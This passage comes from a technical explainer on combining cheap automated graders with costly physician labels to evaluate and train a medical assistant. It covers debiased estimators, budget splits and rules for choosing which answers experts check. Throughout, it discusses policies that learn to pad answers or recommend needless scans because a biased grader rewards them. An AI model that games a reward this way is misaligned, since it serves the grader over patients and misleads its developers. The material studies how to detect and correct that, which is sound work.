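Using some labels to train the grader and others to correct it avoids this problem but wastes information. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) proposes a way to use the same labels for both purposes, and finds that it consistently gives more precise results than splitting them.

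### How the saving depends on agreement

The plain estimator can be worse than ignoring the grader, because subtracting a very noisy mark adds noise. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this with an adjustable weight λ:

estimate = mean expert label + λ × (mean cheap label on all outputs − mean cheap label on the checked outputs).

Setting λ = 0 ignores the grader, and λ = 1 gives the plain difference estimator. The bracketed term averages zero for any λ fixed in advance, so the estimate stays unbiased. When cheap labels are plentiful, the best λ is the covariance between expert and cheap labels divided by the variance of the cheap labels. In the example, this is 0.105/0.16, or about 0.66, which reduces the margin to 3.9 points and saves 30% of the labels.

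With the best weight, the share of expert labels saved equals the squared correlation between the two sets of marks, which is 0.55² = 0.30 here. Halving the number of expert labels requires a correlation of about 0.71. The next table keeps the physicians' pass rate at 65% and the ratio of false passes to false failures at seven to one, and treats the grader's average over all the answers as exact.

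| Grader and physician disagree on | Margin with λ = 1 | Labels saved with λ = 1 | Labels saved with best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of answers | 4.9 points | needs 10% more | 8% |
| 20% | 4.1 | 22% | 30% |
| 10% | 3.0 | 59% | 61% |
| 4% | 1.9 | 83% | 83% |

The weighting matters most when the grader is poor. Once disagreement falls to 10%, both methods save around 60% of the labels, and further effort is better spent improving the grader.

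### Correcting individual rewards

Knowing that the grader is 15 points too generous on average does not help with training. Subtracting 0.15 from every reward would correct the average but leave the policy unchanged, because training depends on which answers score higher than others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that reward models trained on comparisons likewise learn only the differences between rewards. To change what the policy learns, the correction has to change the scores of the particular answers that the grader misjudged.

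One way is to check each answer with a known probability *p* and use this reward:

- if nobody checks the answer: cheap label
- if an expert checks it: cheap label + (expert label − cheap label)/*p*.

An expert checks the answer with probability *p*, so the correction contributes *p* × (expert − cheap)/*p* = expert − cheap on average. Adding this to the cheap label makes the expected reward equal to the expert label. If the grader scores a padded answer at 0.9 and a physician would score it at 0.4, then with *p* = 0.01 the policy receives 0.9 for it 99% of the time and 0.9 − 50 = −49.1 the rest of the time, which averages to 0.4.

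The price is noise. The correction's mean square is (expert − cheap)²/*p*. Subtracting its squared mean leaves a variance of

(expert − cheap)² × (1 − *p*)/*p*.

For a gap of 0.5 and *p* = 0.01, the variance is 24.75, which gives a standard deviation of about 5 on marks that run from 0 to 1. At the developer's 3% checking rate, the standard deviation is still 2.8. The noise is zero when the grader is right and grows in proportion to its error, so a more accurate grader makes training more stable even though the expected reward is the same.

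Training can average rewards over many answers. After about 200 padded answers, around six of them checked by physicians, the standard error of their average reward is 0.2, half the true difference between padded and good answers. But if the policy updates after every 500 answers and 5% are padded, each early update includes only 25 padded answers. In nearly half of these updates, physicians would have checked none of the padded answers, so padding would be rewarded as if no physician were involved.

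This correction also works on side effects. The needless-scan answers from the earlier example would average the physician's 0.3 instead of the grader's 0.7.

However, common training algorithms can undo the correction. Many of them compare several answers to one question and divide each reward by the spread within the group. Suppose a physician checks one answer in a group of eight and lowers its reward far below the others. After the division, that reward is about 2.6 standard deviations below the group's average, almost regardless of whether the grader was wrong by 0.1 or by 0.5. The policy then learns only that the physician's mark was lower, not how much lower. Clipping extreme rewards to keep training stable would also remove most of the correction, because the corrected rewards are the extreme ones.

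### Accepting some bias to reduce the noise

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, work with gradients, the directions in which training adjusts the model. They prove that, outside a special case of perfect correlation, any unbiased combination in their family keeps a variance proportional to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of expert labels in the batch. No quantity of cheap labels can remove it. Their method therefore applies only part of the correction when expert labels are few. If *B* is the bias from using cheap labels and *S* is the variance in the expert signal that the cheap signal cannot explain, the best fraction to apply is

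*a* = *B*²/(*B*² + *S*/*n*).

In the pass-rate example, *B* is 0.15 and *S* is about 0.16. With 400 physician labels, *a* is 0.98, so the developer should apply almost the full correction. With eight labels, *a* is 0.53, and using that value gives a typical error of about 10 points, compared with 14 for the full correction and 15 for no correction. A developer doesn't know *B* and *S* in advance, so the method estimates suitable weights during training.

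Frankel and colleagues report better results than earlier methods of this kind for reward modelling, direct preference training and reinforcement learning, with models of up to 3 billion parameters. But the formula minimises the error of a single update. Over many updates, noise tends to cancel but a bias towards padding does not, so a developer whose grader has such a bias may need a larger *a* than the formula gives.

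### Debiased preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of answers in which the better one is labelled. For each pair, a loss measures how badly the policy's relative preference for the two answers fits the label, and training reduces the average loss. If an automated judge supplies most of the labels, adding a few human-labelled pairs does little to correct the judge's biases, because the automated labels outnumber the human ones.

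Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the difference estimator to this loss. Their debiased DPO (DDPO) minimises

mean loss on AI-labelled pairs − mean of *w* × (loss with AI label − loss with human label) on human-labelled pairs.

The subtracted part, the residual correction, estimates how much the loss changes when AI labels replace human ones. If the judge often prefers padded answers and people do not, the correction cancels the incentive to pad.

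The weight *w* is a density ratio that adjusts for human-labelled pairs that came from a different model than the AI-labelled pairs. It is the probability that the model behind the AI-labelled data would produce the two answers, divided by the probability that the model behind the human-labelled data would. If the first model is twice as likely as the second to produce each answer, the pair has a weight of 4. When both sets come from the same model, *w* is always 1.

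The theory makes four assumptions. The class of policies must be able to represent the true reward, and must not be too complex. The density ratios and the starting model's probabilities must stay above some minimum ε. The judge and the humans must disagree at a limited rate ν. The policy's shortfall from the best possible is then at most of the order of

[√(*v*/*N*) + √(*v*ν/*n*) + √ν × (error in *w*)]/(βε),

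where *v* measures the complexity of the policy class and β is the strength of the drift penalty. There are *N* AI-labelled pairs and *n* human-labelled ones.

Taken literally, the middle term overstates how many human labels can be saved. At a disagreement rate of 20%, it makes each human label worth five, but the pass-rate example had the same rate and saved only 22% of the labels, because the physicians' marks had a variance of only 0.2275 to begin with. A bigger problem is that a language model gives any particular long answer an extremely small probability, which makes ε tiny and the bound enormous. The formula is useful for showing what helps (agreement, human labels and accurate density ratios), but a developer cannot use it to calculate how many labels to buy.

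In the main experiments, Xia and colleagues randomly flipped 40% of the labels in preference datasets to imitate an AI judge, then restored the correct labels for a random 20% of pairs. A further experiment used a real 1.7-billion-parameter language model as the weak judge and a 30-billion-parameter model in place of humans. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs. The table gives win rates against the starting model for film reviews and against reference answers for the other tasks. Where there were two randomness settings, it uses the lower one.

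| Task | DPO on mixed labels | DDPO | DPO on all correct labels | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% | 77% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 90% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 92% |
| Dialogue, real weak judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% | 60% |

The bottom row is the most relevant to a medical grader because a real judge's mistakes are systematic, unlike random flips. DDPO still helped there but closed less of the gap.

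The results are hard to apply for two reasons. Xia and colleagues did not report DPO trained on the human-labelled 20% alone, so it is unclear whether the AI labels improved the results. In the main tests, the human-labelled pairs came from the same pool as the rest, so every density ratio was 1 and the reweighting was not tested.

Their other method, debiased identity preference optimisation (DIPO), generates new answers during training. An AI judge estimates how often a human would prefer the current policy's answers to the starting model's, and DIPO corrects this estimate using the human-labelled pairs. As the policy changes, DIPO recalculates the density ratios to give more weight to human-labelled answers that resemble the policy's current output. In theory, DIPO is less sensitive to estimation errors than DDPO, because its overall error depends mostly on the product of the errors in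 the judge and in the density ratios, so an accurate estimate of either reduces the effect of errors in the other.

The results were weaker, though. On summaries with flipped labels, DIPO raised the win rate from 66.2% to 71.7%, while a full set of correct labels gave 85.3%. A simpler existing method with no bias correction reached 73.1%. Giving human labels extra weight raised DIPO's win rate to 77.6%, which suggests the basic version underused them.

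### When an expert can only rule something out

Some experts can reliably reject an answer without knowing the right one. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not cardiac but unsure whether it is neurological or infectious. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of rejection a complementary label. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such labels.

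Suppose each case belongs to one of *K* specialties, each with one specialist. For every case, the developer picks a specialist at random and asks whether the case belongs to that specialist's field. A "yes" gives an ordinary label, while a "no" gives a complementary label, which identifies one specialty the case doesn't belong to. Because the specialist is chosen at random, every wrong specialty is equally likely to be ruled out.

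Let *A* be the model's accuracy and *q* the share of complementary cases in which the model avoids the option the specialist ruled out. A correct model answer always avoids it. A wrong one is equally likely to be any of the *K* − 1 wrong options as far as the specialist's choice is concerned, so it matches the ruled-out option with probability 1/(*K* − 1). Therefore

*q* = *A* + (1 − *A*) × (*K* − 2)/(*K* − 1), which rearranges to *A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

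With five specialties, a model that avoids the ruled-out option 92% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 4 × 0.92 − 3 = 68%. The multiplication by four also magnifies sampling error. With *K* options and accuracy *A*, matching the precision of one ordinary label takes 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* complementary labels, or about 5.4 here.

Complementary labels are more useful when combined with ordinary ones. If the developer asks about 2,000 cases, she can expect about 400 ordinary labels and 1,600 complementary ones. The ordinary labels alone give a margin of 4.6 points. Yin and colleagues average the estimates from the two kinds of label, weighting each by the inverse of its variance, which reduces the margin to 3.5 points. A maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the accuracy that makes both sets of answers most probable, does about as well.

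They tested this on multiple-choice questions in medicine, science, mathematics and general knowledge, usually with 300 ordinary labels. Estimates from ordinary labels alone differed from the accuracy on the full dataset by 1.9 points on average. Adding *K* − 1 complementary labels for every ordinary one reduced the average difference to 1.4 points. When there are many options, complementary labels add little. On 496 financial reports from 16 industries, the complementary estimate had a standard deviation of 16.5 points, and including it reduced the standard deviation of the overall estimate only from 7.1 to 6.5 points.

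Yin and colleagues also used complementary labels to guide two programs that automatically design sequences of language-model calls. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on science, mathematics and medical-abstract tests. One program's accuracy on the medical abstracts was 61.6% when it searched using the raw score *q* and 67.8% when it used the corrected accuracy, but on the science questions the raw score worked better. The correction is linear and cannot change which of two systems scores higher on the same cases, so the difference probably came from chance or from how the program responded to scores on a different scale.

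All these labels came from known answers, not from real specialists, so the experiments leave out clinical mistakes and overlapping fields. The method also requires choosing the specialist at random. Hospitals normally send a cardiologist the cases that look cardiac, and those are the cases in which a model is most likely to guess "cardiac" wrongly. If the ruled-out option matched half of the model's wrong answers instead of the quarter expected from random choice, a model with 68% accuracy would appear to have 36%. Yin and colleagues note that the method also needs a fixed list of options. It suits diagnosis and triage much better than open-ended advice about warfarin.

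### When the policy changes after the sample is drawn

A correction measured on one version of the policy can be badly wrong for the next. In the earlier example with four kinds of answer, the grader and the physician give the starting model the same average score, 0.49, so the measured correction is zero. The gap between their averages then grows to 0.06 at *b* = 5, 0.18 at *b* = 10 and 0.42 at *b* = 20. A developer who still used the original correction at *b* = 20 would report a score of 0.87 for a policy whose true score is 0.45. Her margin of error would not account for this gap, because it applies only to the starting model's answers.

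Weighting old labels by density ratios can sometimes make them usable for the new policy. Padded answers rise from 5% of the total to 85%, so each padded answer in the original sample should get a weight of 17. About 20 of the 400 checked answers would be padded, and those 20 would carry 85% of the total weight. A standard approximation of the effective sample size is the number of labels divided by one plus the chi-squared divergence between the new and old policies. For the 400 labels, this gives about 208 at *b* = 5, 94 at *b* = 10 and 28 at *b* = 20.

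This is harder with real language models because the ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its words. If a new policy makes each of 500 words 1% more likely, the answer becomes about 145 times as likely. A few such answers can dominate the correction. DIPO therefore limits extreme ratios, but its guarantee assumes that the true ratios lie within the limits. If they do not, limiting them brings back some of the bias. Reweighting also cannot correct for kinds of answers that the old policy never gave.

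Fresh checks on the current policy's answers avoid these problems if the marks arrive before the policy changes. Even then, the grader saves fewer labels as its correlation with the physicians falls during training. The way answers are chosen for checking can also bias the estimate. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work applying these estimators to AI evaluation assumes a sampling scheme that does not depend on earlier results. If a developer sends physicians more of the kinds of answers that looked suspicious last week, she needs to record each answer's probability of selection and weight the answer by the inverse of that probability. Otherwise the sample will exaggerate the problems she was looking for.

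## Dividing a budget between expert labels and cheap labels

The corrections above assume a fixed number of physician labels, but a developer also has to decide how many to buy. At six minutes an answer and $200 an hour, a physician's label costs $20. A nurse might supply a rougher pass-or-fail mark for $2. The developer's $60,000 budget would buy 3,000 physician labels, 30,000 nurse labels or a mixture, and the best mixture depends on how much a model can learn from labels that are often wrong.

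### Learning more than the labels contain

A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can become more accurate than those labels. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI named this effect weak-to-strong generalisation in 2023. The usual explanation is that the strong model already learned most of what the task requires from its original training on text, and the labels mainly identify the task. Labels that are right 80% of the time identify it fairly well. The model also has trouble imitating errors that follow no pattern it can represent, so it does not reproduce some of them.

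Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered, which is how much of the possible improvement over the weak labeller the strong model achieves. On one task in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a small model scored 83.8% and a larger one trained on correct answers scored 93.4%. If the larger model scored 88.6% when trained only on the small model's labels, it would have recovered half the gap.

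A strong model needs enough weak labels to outperform the weak teacher that produced them. In a small experiment in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a strong model given 75 weak labels memorised them and did about as well as its teacher. With 2,000 labels it outperformed the teacher, and with 20,000 it did so early in training but got worse when trained for too long.

However, adding more weak labels cannot remove a consistent bias. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves, for its own model of the problem, that training on biased weak labels does not converge on the right answer. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that models trained by weak teachers still perform worse than models trained on correct answers, and that confidently wrong labels do the most harm when new cases differ from the training cases. Some correct labels are therefore worth buying.

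### Three budget regimes

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested this directly. They turned standard language tests of reading comprehension, science, everyday social reasoning and similar skills into yes-or-no questions, so guessing scores 50%. The strong model was Llama-3 8B. The weak labels came from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a model one-sixteenth the size, which they first trained on 8,000 correct answers. The dataset's correct answers served as expert labels, at a notional price of $1 each, compared with 10 cents for a weak label.

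In their main method, the strong model trains on weak labels until its performance on held-out weak labels stops improving, then trains on a separate set of correct labels. The held-out labels count towards the budget. The next table gives the best accuracy they reached at each budget, averaged over three of the tests. The shares of money apply to the main method and are calculated from the rounded shares of labels.

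| Budget | Accuracy | Weak share of labels | Weak share of money | Accuracy with two examples in the prompt | Accuracy with uncertainty sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 60% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 70% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | about half | 77% | 79% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | about 4% | 84% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 87% |

With a budget of up to $65, the developer should buy only weak labels. Mallen and Belrose call this the quantity-dominant regime. For $65, the developer could buy 65 correct labels, which are too few to teach the model the task, or 650 weak ones, which would at least improve its performance.

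With a budget of $257, the best purchase is roughly 1,220 weak labels and 135 correct ones. This is the mixed regime, in which the developer can afford enough weak labels for the model to learn nearly all it can from them. Beyond that point, the model learns less from another dollar of weak labels than from another dollar of correct ones. About 90% of the labels purchased are weak, but about half of the money goes to correct ones.

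A budget of $4,097 falls in the quality-dominant regime, where the developer can buy enough correct labels to train the model almost fully, and buying weak labels only leaves less money for correct ones.

The boundaries between regimes are approximate. Averaging over five tests, Mallen and Belrose put the start of the quality-dominant regime at $1,024, but on the three tests in the table, the best purchase at $1,025 still included some weak labels. The exact split may not matter much at that budget, since the version with uncertainty sampling did best with 90% weak labels instead of 30% and reached the same 82%.

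The price of weak labels matters more. When a weak label cost 50 cents, the main method's best accuracy on a $257 budget fell from 77% to 63%, and the best purchase on a $1,025 budget included no weak labels. Mallen and Belrose describe their qualitative results as not very sensitive to the price, which seems right about the order of the regimes but not about where each one begins. The budgets also leave out the 8,000 correct answers used to train the weak labeller, which alone would cost about twice the largest budget. The results therefore apply better to a developer who already has a cheap labeller than to one who must build it.

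The mixed regime was also less pronounced when a better weak labeller, a model eight times larger, supplied the weak labels, because those labels were more effective on their own.

### Prompts, uncertain cases and larger models

Mallen and Belrose found that the most reliable improvement was to put two labelled examples in the prompt during training, which cost almost nothing. The examples probably made the task clearer to the model, and they raised accuracy by 5 points at a budget of $65 and by 1 or 2 points at the largest budgets. Correct labels on these examples made little difference, so they used weak ones, but the accuracy of the labels used for training mattered a great deal.

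Prompting with examples and no training scored 58% at every budget. This was the best result at $5, which bought too few labels to train on. Mallen and Belrose doubted that the result would hold for tasks less like ordinary text.

With uncertainty sampling, the developer buys correct labels for the questions on which the weakly trained model is closest to 50–50. This gained 2 points at $257, about the size of the variation between repeated runs, and nothing elsewhere. The developer also has to wait for expert labels halfway through training. Mallen and Belrose also tried adding a training term that rewards confident predictions, but it did not help much.

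Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, even 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out what Llama-3 8B knew, but 256 brought out most of what the 70-billion-parameter version knew. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with ten correct labels, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepted, so Mallen and Belrose could not find any budget at which weak labels helped it. They treat this as weak evidence, because OpenAI's service differs from their own set-up in several ways and the company may already have trained the model on similar questions. The result still fits Shlegeris's suggestion that larger models may be best trained with fewer, more expensive labels. It also means the dollar thresholds in the table, which come from a 2024 model, are probably too high for a current one.

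### From yes-or-no questions to trained policies

In the medical example, these results apply most directly to training the grader, because deciding whether an answer passes is a yes-or-no question and the developer can collect the answers in advance. They apply less directly to training the assistant itself. Mallen and Belrose point out that a model that has to produce long outputs or take actions must also explore, and may seldom receive a reward. They did not test the effect of either difficulty, or tasks that require more than 99% accuracy.

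Reinforcement learning also changes the order in which the labels are used. In their method, the correct labels come last and can repair what the weak labels taught. In a typical reinforcement learning run, the weak signal is used until the end, so the policy has time to find the signal's errors. When Ye and Benton trained policies this way, they used most of their expert samples to track over-optimisation and choose between proxy rewards, rather than to teach the policy. The yes-or-no experiments include no comparable use of expert labels.

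In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and machine-made preference data across a range of budgets for training models that write whole answers. They trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to give helpful replies or to summarise posts, first by imitating preferred answers and then with DPO. A human comparison cost an estimated $1.30, while generating and labelling a pair of answers by machine cost one or two cents. From $100 to $1,000, machine-made data matched or beat human data every time. At $13,000, human data beat the best machine-made result for two of the three models on helpfulness and for none on summaries.

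This fits a quantity-dominant regime at small budgets, but Banerjee and colleagues found no regime in which a mix did best. They spent $13,000 on combinations, 95% to 99% of it on human data, and on average no combination beat the better of the two sources used alone. Summaries by Llama-3.1 8B won 52% to 56% of comparisons with reference answers using the combinations, 59% using only human data, and 72% using only machine-made data.

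The conflict with Mallen and Belrose may be smaller than it looks. Banerjee and colleagues combined the two sources in a single run, whereas Mallen and Belrose trained on the weak labels first and the correct ones afterwards. The human labels came from the public and from paid annotators of ordinary text, so they may not have been much more accurate than the machine's. The two sources also differed in their answers, not just their labels, so part of the advantage could come from better writing to imitate. A language model judged the results, although it agreed with two human raters about as often as they agreed with each other.

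Training a policy directly on a few hundred expert labels can make it worse. In their experiments, Qwen-2.5 7B won 41% of summary comparisons before training and only 20% after training on 230 human examples. It needed about 6,000 examples to recover its original win rate.

### Using people to clean a large pool of cheap labels

Money for experts can also go toward improving the cheap labels. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million public pairs of answers with the better one labelled. Language models had written or labelled nearly all of them. The researchers used a much smaller amount of human work to decide which pairs to trust, then trained reward models on the 26 million they kept.

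The human stage ran for eight rounds. Annotators labelled some pairs under a strict protocol that required looking up facts and checking that code ran. They could consult language models but had to make the final judgement themselves. In each round, the researchers trained a reward model on machine-labelled pairs and tested it against the human labels. Where the model was wrong or unsure, they fetched similar pairs from the unchecked pool, up to eight for each mistake. Several language models then labelled the new pairs after seeing the most similar human-labelled examples. This stage produced roughly a million pairs.

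The next stage was automated. It kept a pair if the best reward model so far agreed with the pair's existing label. Otherwise, the language models judged the pair again, using human-labelled examples as a guide. A second filter used a reward model trained only on human-checked pairs. It kept a pair if that model agreed with the label and either the language models or the best reward model did too.

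In a test on an early version of the data, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the small starting set did not improve the model. With curation, 290,000 pairs were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion.

Experiments on the first round suggest that the gain depended on human labels and on the effort behind each one. Filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points to what they achieved alone. Human labelling added 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, 1.1 when they had written criteria for each pair, and 3.2 when they followed the full protocol, which included search engines and language models.

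The benefits carried over to reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, Llama-3.1 8B averaged 33.2 on four instruction-following tests. It averaged 34.4 after training against an older Skywork reward model and 40.9 after training against the new one. This is reassuring because reward models' benchmark scores often fail to predict how well the models train a policy.

A medical developer could not simply copy the Skywork budget. Liu and colleagues estimate that each human-labelled pair cost between $0.10 and $0.70. Fewer than 20 annotators together labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, or very roughly 100,000 pairs. Some of them were researchers who worked unpaid. If each pair took a physician half an hour, as detailed comparisons did in the *ProMedical* project, 100,000 pairs would cost $10 million. The Skywork annotators were also not specialists. When a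 question was beyond them, they relied on language models with search tools, which is risky if the human labels are meant to catch the models' mistakes.

The paper's advice on budgeting also needs correcting. Its worked example divides $50,000 among 50,000 human labels at 50 cents each, 500,000 guided machine labels at 5 cents each, and several million automated checks at 1 cent each, but the first two items use up the whole budget. Halving the guided labels would free $12,500, enough for 1.25 million automated checks.

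### Improving demonstrations instead of preferences

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) examines what to do with comparisons when every label is unreliable. Developers usually train a model to imitate demonstrations, which are example answers, and then improve it with comparisons between its own answers. In the paper's experiments, a small model supplied both the demonstrations and the comparisons for a larger one on three tasks: school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely.

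The larger models trained by imitation outperformed the small models they imitated, but fell well short of what correct demonstrations would have achieved. Further training with DPO on the unreliable comparisons added little or nothing. DPO did improve the model on mathematics when the comparisons were always right, so the method itself was working.

Ye and colleagues trace the failure to the drift penalty. With a weak penalty, the model over-optimised against the errors in the comparisons. A strong penalty prevented this but kept the model close to its starting point, which already included mistakes learned from the demonstrations. Correcting those mistakes required a larger change than the penalty allowed.

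Their alternative, iterative label refinement, spends the comparisons on the demonstrations:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train a separate model on each.
2. Have each model write new answers to the questions in the half it has not seen. On questions from its own half, it would tend to repeat the mistakes it had memorised.
3. Ask the annotator to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
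4. Replace the demonstration if the annotator prefers the new answer, up to 15% of the dataset per round. If there are more, use those the annotator is most confident about.
5. Train a fresh model on the revised dataset, then repeat.

Each round starts from the original untuned model, so the result can differ greatly from the first imitation model without a reward to over-optimise. A mistaken comparison adds one bad demonstration to the dataset or leaves one there, but the data improve as long as the annotator picks the better answer more than half the time. Refinement beat DPO in all four settings. It needed the comparisons, because performance fell when new answers replaced demonstrations without an annotator comparing the two.

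They repeated the test with people working under time pressure. Workers had one or two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison. One worker explained "random forest", a machine-learning method, as a kind of woodland, and another worker later replaced this with the model's correct explanation. Over two rounds of 1,000 comparisons, refinement kept improving the model while DPO levelled off.

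The workers' comparisons were fairly reliable, so this was a milder test than the ones with small models. Ye and colleagues tested only DPO, and reinforcement learning with a separate reward model might behave differently. Refinement also doesn't protect against a shared bias. If the annotator consistently preferred padded answers, each round could replace up to 15% of the demonstrations with padded ones. For the medical developer, the finding is most useful if nurses or a language model wrote the assistant's demonstrations. A physician may do more good by spending six minutes replacing a bad demonstration than by comparing two answers from a model that has already learned from it.

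### Finding the right mixture with a pilot

Choosing a cheap labeller by how often it agrees with an expert can go badly wrong, as Li and Cai (2026) prove for simple linear models in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. They construct two cases in which the weak labellers have the same average squared error, 5, but the resulting student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student inherits only the labelling errors it can represent, and a labeller's accuracy does not show how much of its error is of that kind. Unlabelled data cannot show this either, but a modest number of correct labels can. A pilot should therefore compare cheap labellers by training models on their labels and testing those models.

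Suppose the medical developer wants to train a pass-or-fail grader and is deciding between physician labels at $20 and nurse labels at $2. She could proceed as follows:

1. Draw 400 answers at random, have physicians label them, and never train on them. This test set costs $8,000.
2. Train graders on 1,000 and then 2,000 nurse labels, which costs $4,000.
3. Buy another 200 physician labels for $4,000. Train one set of graders on 50, 100 and 200 of these alone, and another set on the 2,000 nurse labels first and the physician labels afterwards.
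4. Repeat each training run at least three times and average the results. In Mallen and Belrose's tests, repeated runs usually varied by 1 to 3 points, and in one case by 10.

The results might look like this. The numbers are invented.

| Physician labels used in training | Physician labels only | Nurse labels first | Advantage of nurse labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 59% | 75% | 16 points |
| 100 | 68% | 76% | 8 points |
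| 200 | 74% | 78% | 4 points |

Suppose also that nurse labels alone gave 72% with 1,000 labels and 73% with 2,000. The second 1,000 nurse labels cost $2,000 and added 1 point, while the first 100 physician labels cost the same and added 3 points. More nurse labels are therefore a poor purchase. If the second 1,000 had added more than the physician labels, she would be in the quantity-dominant regime and should keep buying nurse labels.

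The trend down the last column is a better guide to the full budget than the bottom row alone. The best grader in the bottom row used both kinds of label, which suggests a mixed regime, but a pilot has a small budget, and small budgets favour cheap labels. The advantage of starting with nurse labels halves each time the number of physician labels doubles. The developer has $44,000 left, enough for 2,200 more physician labels. If she spends half of it on training the grader and keeps half for checking later versions of the policy, she will have about 1,300 physician labels to train on, and the advantage should shrink to about 0.6 points. She is heading for the quality-dominant regime and should stop buying nurse labels. If the advantage had stayed near 8 points at all three sizes, a mixture would still be worth paying for.

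She shouldn't read much into any single gap. If exactly one of two graders is right on 10% of the 400 test answers, the margin of error on the difference in their accuracy is about 3 points. A steady trend over three sizes is more convincing, and she could test whether it continues with another 100 or 200 physician labels.

If an automated grader replaces the nurses, the cheap labels are nearly free, and she only has to decide whether to train on them first. She should still try several quantities, since too much training on weak labels can make a model worse. She should also include the untrained model in the comparison, in case training on a small set of expert labels does harm.

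## Choosing which cases the expert judges

After deciding how many physician labels to buy, the developer has to choose which answers the physicians will see. The earlier examples used random sampling, which gives an unbiased estimate of the grader's errors but means the physicians spend most of their time confirming correct marks. If the grader is wrong on 20% of answers, physicians will find about 600 mistakes in 3,000 random checks. With a more selective rule, they could find several times as many, but they may miss some kinds of mistake altogether.

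### Four selection rules

Suppose the 100,000 answers in the medical run fall into three kinds. The grader's confidence is the probability it assigns to its pass-or-fail verdict being correct. The numbers are invented.

| Kind of answer | Number | Grader's confidence | Grader wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 70,000 | 96% | 4% |
| Borderline | 20,000 | 60% | 40% |
| Overlooks a drug interaction | 10,000 | 96% | 92% |

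The interaction answers resemble the aspirin advice. The rubric has no item about the interaction, so the grader confidently passes them.

With random selection, about 300 of the 3,000 checks fall on interaction answers and find 276 mistakes. Random selection can also reveal problems nobody has thought of. An error that occurs in one answer per thousand has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 3,000 random checks, although the expected three or so examples may be too few to explain it.

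Uncertainty sampling sends experts the answers on which the grader is least confident. All 3,000 checks go to borderline answers and find 1,200 mistakes, twice as many as random selection. They find none of the 9,200 interaction mistakes, because the grader marks those answers with high confidence. Reweighting the labels afterwards cannot correct for this, since high-confidence answers had no chance of being selected. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagree on borderline answers, so this method also collects the least reliable expert labels. In Mallen and Belrose's budget experiments, uncertainty sampling helped at only one budget, by 2 points.

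The measure of uncertainty matters too. In *CoAnnotating*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2023) divided text-classification work between people and ChatGPT on six datasets. They put each question to ChatGPT in seven wordings and measured its uncertainty by the confidence it reported and by the entropy of its seven answers, which is 0 when all seven agree and about 0.68 when they split four to three. Lower entropy went with better agreement with human labels on all the datasets. Reported confidence was less dependable. On a set of news articles, 94% of the reported scores were between 0.8 and 1, so they hardly separated good labels from bad ones. On a test of whether two sentences were paraphrases, labels with higher reported confidence agreed less well with human labels. Allocating work by uncertainty improved the final classifier by up to 21% over random allocation.

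Entropy would not help the medical developer, however, because seven wordings of a prompt that all use the same rubric would probably all produce a confident pass for the aspirin answer.

A third rule selects the answers on which the expert is most likely to disagree with the grader. Predicting disagreement requires some expert labels. Suppose the developer first has physicians check 600 random answers, including about 60 interaction answers, of which the grader marked 55 wrongly. She trains a model to predict disagreement from an answer's text, and its predictions direct the remaining 2,400 checks to interaction answers. The physicians then find about 2,300 mistakes in total, nearly four times as many as with random selection. But the model can recognise only the kinds of mistake that appeared in the first sample, and a kind that occurs in one answer per thousand has a 55% chance of not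 appearing in 600 random checks.

Finding the most mistakes is also a poor goal in itself. The 55 interaction mistakes in the first sample may be enough for the developer to write the missing rubric item, which could correct most of the other 9,000, so another 2,400 examples of the same mistake would add little. A label on a borderline answer may correct only that answer. To route by expected benefit, the developer therefore estimates how much a label would improve the trained model, based on how many other answers it would help correct and how harmful their errors are. This is the right quantity to maximise, but it is the hardest to estimate, because she has to predict the effect of a label before she has it.

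### Targeted correction with RLTHF

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, select by predicted disagreement without needing any human labels to begin the search. The name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. The method starts with pairs of answers and works as follows:

1. A general-purpose language model labels the better answer in every pair, using a description of the task, the user's principles and a few examples.
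2. A reward model trains on these labels. For each pair, the researchers subtract its score for the rejected answer from its score for the preferred one. A large positive gap means that the pair fits the pattern the reward model learned from all the labels. A gap near zero or below it means that the reward model found little support for the label, even though it trained on it.
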